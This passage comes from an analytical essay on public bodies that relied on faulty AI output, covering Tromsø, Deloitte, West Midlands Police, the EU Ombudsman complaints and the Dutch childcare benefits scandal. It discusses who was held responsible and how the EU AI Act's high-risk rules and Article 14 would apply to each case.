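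PwC concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, since the city council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That decision explains why the city proposed closures, but not why it chose these eight schools. In September 2025 iTromsø obtained several hundred pages of chat logs and reported that someone had asked ChatGPT which schools could close. The question alone doesn't show that the city used the answer. But PwC had not independently verified the information it received, which weakens its conclusion.

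The logs became public because the county governor ruled, after months of appeals, that Norway's freedom of information law covers them. Officials there must now expect that outsiders may read their prompts.

Choosing which schools to close is not on the high-risk list, because the education entry concerns assessments of individual people, such as admission decisions. Article 14 would therefore not have covered the decision, even if the AI Act had applied in Norway at the time. But the labelling duty for published text would apply to a city in the EU that published the same chapter unchecked today.

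### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). According to Paoli (2025), the July 2025 report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version later disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model.

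Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. A welfare academic noticed them and contacted a journalist, whose questions reached the department. A deputy secretary forwarded the questions to Deloitte and demanded a response the same day, according to an email that DEWR has released. The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August 2025.

Deloitte answered to the department. On 14 October its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to the department's most senior official. In the letter, *Apology* (2025), Deloitte accepts responsibility for failing to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes" and does not mention AI. Deloitte also refunded more than A$97,000, CFO Dive reports. That was about 22% of the contract's original value of roughly A$440,000.

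The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed, which may be why it accepted a partial refund. PwC defended the Tromsø proposal in much the same way. But if a recommendation stays the same after some of its sources turn out to be invented, it probably depended little on those sources. A reader who trusted the report because it looked well researched was misled either way.

Deloitte's use of AI to help write a review would not be high-risk under the Act. The welfare system it reviewed is closer to the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include AI that public authorities use to reduce or revoke benefits, though not software that only applies fixed rules. The Act could therefore require human oversight of an AI system that penalises jobseekers without requiring it for AI used to help write a review of that system.

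### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. It relied mainly on West Midlands Police. A police report for the group's meeting on 24 October referred to a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

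This error cannot explain the original decision to impose the ban, though news coverage often presented it as a reason. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the evidence for the Home Secretary. He notes in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that the group had already made its decision on 16 October. He lists eight inaccuracies in the police report and traces only the West Ham match to AI.

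MPs later found that AI had played a larger part. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the police's main claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The police included some of the AI-sourced information in a letter to the group on 10 October, before the decision. AI output may therefore have contributed to the ban, although the police did not repeat the letter's errors in their oral briefing on 16 October.

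The usual checks did not happen. Some of the report's contents bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence was not involved in preparing it. The advisory group did little to challenge what it received. Cooke and the MPs both found that confirmation bias had led the police, who had come to see the Maccabi fans as unusually dangerous, to accept claims that supported this view. The false match fitted their case, so nobody had much incentive to look it up.

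After the report leaked, *The Sunday Times* wrote in November 2025 that Dutch police disputed parts of it. On 1 December, MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He said the information came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and that the information came from a Google search. Another interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the source was Copilot, and Guildford corrected his evidence in writing on 12 January.

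The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. It still criticised him for not finding out, since MPs had asked him about AI five weeks before the second hearing.

Responsibility was easy to pass on because several bodies were involved. In Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood tells MPs that the council took the decision on the advisory group's advice, and that the group acted on a police recommendation. The elected police and crime commissioner, who is supposed to hold the chief constable to account, had told the committee that the advisory group was accountable for the decision. The committee concluded that he had put defending the chief constable above that duty.

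Mahmood told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford. She had no power to dismiss him but announced that she would introduce new powers (Fox, *Dr John Fox, Senior Lecturer in Police Studies, writes for The Conversation*). Guildford announced his retirement two days later. *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism* (Jacques, 2026) quotes him as blaming a "political and media frenzy" that had become detrimental to the force.

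In August 2026, after Guildford had retired, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that he, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is examining whether Guildford failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two more senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC had made no findings at that point, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

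The force has blocked all access to Copilot, LBC reports. This prevents one kind of error, but Cooke did not trace the other seven inaccuracies to the tool. For example, the report said police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Checking each factual claim against its source could have caught both this error and the false match.

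Using Copilot to research a football match would probably not be high-risk, because the AI Act's law enforcement entries mostly concern assessments of individuals, and the ban applied to all away fans. Even if Article 14 had covered this use, it might not have helped, because the evidence suggests that the use was unauthorised. The force could not have assigned an overseer to a system that it did not know its staff were using. Staff could also already disregard Copilot's answer, which is the most important ability in Article 14.

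### Complaints about EU institutions

Two complaints to the European Ombudsman concern AI use in EU administration. Neither has established that AI output was wrong.

In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about the Commission's use of generative AI in public documents. RTÉ reports that the council's evidence included a Commission reply to a request for documents, with at least one link from ChatGPT. The link shows that someone used ChatGPT, but not that the reply contained an error or that nobody checked it.

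The complaint shows why disclosure matters. The European Ombudsman had earlier proposed that the Commission consider telling people when it uses AI to prepare a reply and what the AI did. If the Commission had done this, the organisation would not have had to work out from a link that AI was used. Answering a request for documents is not listed in Annex III, so this use is not high-risk, and Article 14 would not have required disclosure even if it were.

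The second complaint may have higher stakes because it involves a funding decision. A Polish company complained about the evaluation of its proposal under the EIC Accelerator, an EU programme that funds innovative companies. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals*, the Ombudsman asked the Commission and its agency EISMEA what rules apply when outside experts use AI, how the two bodies assess the risks, and whether experts must disclose that they used it. She also planned to inspect documents.

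The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists this as one of three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration. The complaint about ChatGPT is not among them.

The applicant is a company, so the evaluation is outside Annex III. But the agency may struggle to meet its duty of care and its duty to give reasons if it does not know which experts used a chatbot. The Ombudsman can criticise the agency and recommend changes, but she cannot fine it or annul its decision. The company would have to go to court to have the decision annulled.

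### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is older and did far more damage. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and select the riskiest for manual checks. The model considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed the selected files received no information about why the model had given those files high scores.

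The model was only part of the problem. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake, such as a missing document, could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. Many families fell deeply into debt. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, though the model was not the cause in every case.

Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years exposing what had happened. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The whole government resigned in January 2021, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one too. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality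 data. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

Unlike the chatbots, this system scored individual people, and its output determined whose benefits officials would investigate. It would very probably be high-risk under the benefits entry, and the filter would not exempt it because it profiled applicants.

Article 14 could have helped by requiring a system that let officials interpret the score and reject it. A reviewer who saw that nationality had raised a parent's score could have challenged it. But human oversight of the model would not have changed the repayment rules. An official could have reviewed a file carefully, found a real but trivial mistake, and still demanded the whole year's benefit back.

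### Who bore the consequences?

| Case | Who bore the main consequences | Would the system be high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | The education director, who gave up her post | No |
| Deloitte | The contractor, which apologised and repaid part of its fee | No |
| West Midlands Police | The chief constable, who retired; he, three officers and a staff member are under investigation | Probably not |
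| Complaints about EU institutions | No individual; the institutions answer to the Ombudsman | No |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The state, which paid fines and compensation; the government also resigned | Very probably |

Heads and managers answered first in most of these cases, including some who had not known about the AI use. This is some evidence against the worry that the person nearest to the tool always takes the blame. But the consequences for leaders were often mild. Henriksen kept a job with the city, Guildford retired, and Rutte returned to office. The West Midlands staff member could be dismissed if the investigation finds gross misconduct, which would be a harsher consequence than some of the people in charge faced.

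Deloitte was the only contractor to return money for faulty AI output. It had promised the department a competent report under contract. Tromsø and West Midlands Police had used general-purpose chatbots themselves, and nobody had promised them that a particular answer would be right. A public body that does its own research with a chatbot saves a consultant's fee but has no consultant to claim against if the output is wrong.

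Nobody escaped responsibility by blaming the tool. Guildford attributed the information first to social media scraping, then to Google and finally to Copilot, but MPs wanted to know why nobody had checked it. Gorton's apology avoided this problem by discussing only Deloitte's review. The Tromsø and West Midlands inquiries did not make Microsoft or OpenAI, which make Copilot and ChatGPT, answer for the errors. Both inquiries treated the output as something the public body had chosen to use.

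### Errors that nobody discovered

These are only the cases that came to light, so they cannot show how often public bodies rely on faulty AI output, and they are probably unrepresentative. In Tromsø and Australia, outsiders who knew the subject found the errors in published documents. In Birmingham, journalists could compare the police report with the Dutch account only because someone had leaked the report. Such readers seldom see a confidential brief to a minister. The known cases also leave out the times when human review worked, because errors caught before publication don't become scandals.

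Invented sources are also unusually easy to prove. Suppose AI invents a source in 40 government reports and distorts a real study when summarizing it in 60 others. If outsiders discover half of the invented sources but only 5% of the distorted summaries, the public will learn of 20 invented sources and three distorted summaries. Invented sources will then make up 87% of the known cases but only 40% of all the errors.

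An office that focused on errors reported in the news might therefore overlook distorted summaries, which are more common in this example. To estimate its own error rate, it would have to recheck a random sample of its AI-assisted work, including documents nobody has complained about.
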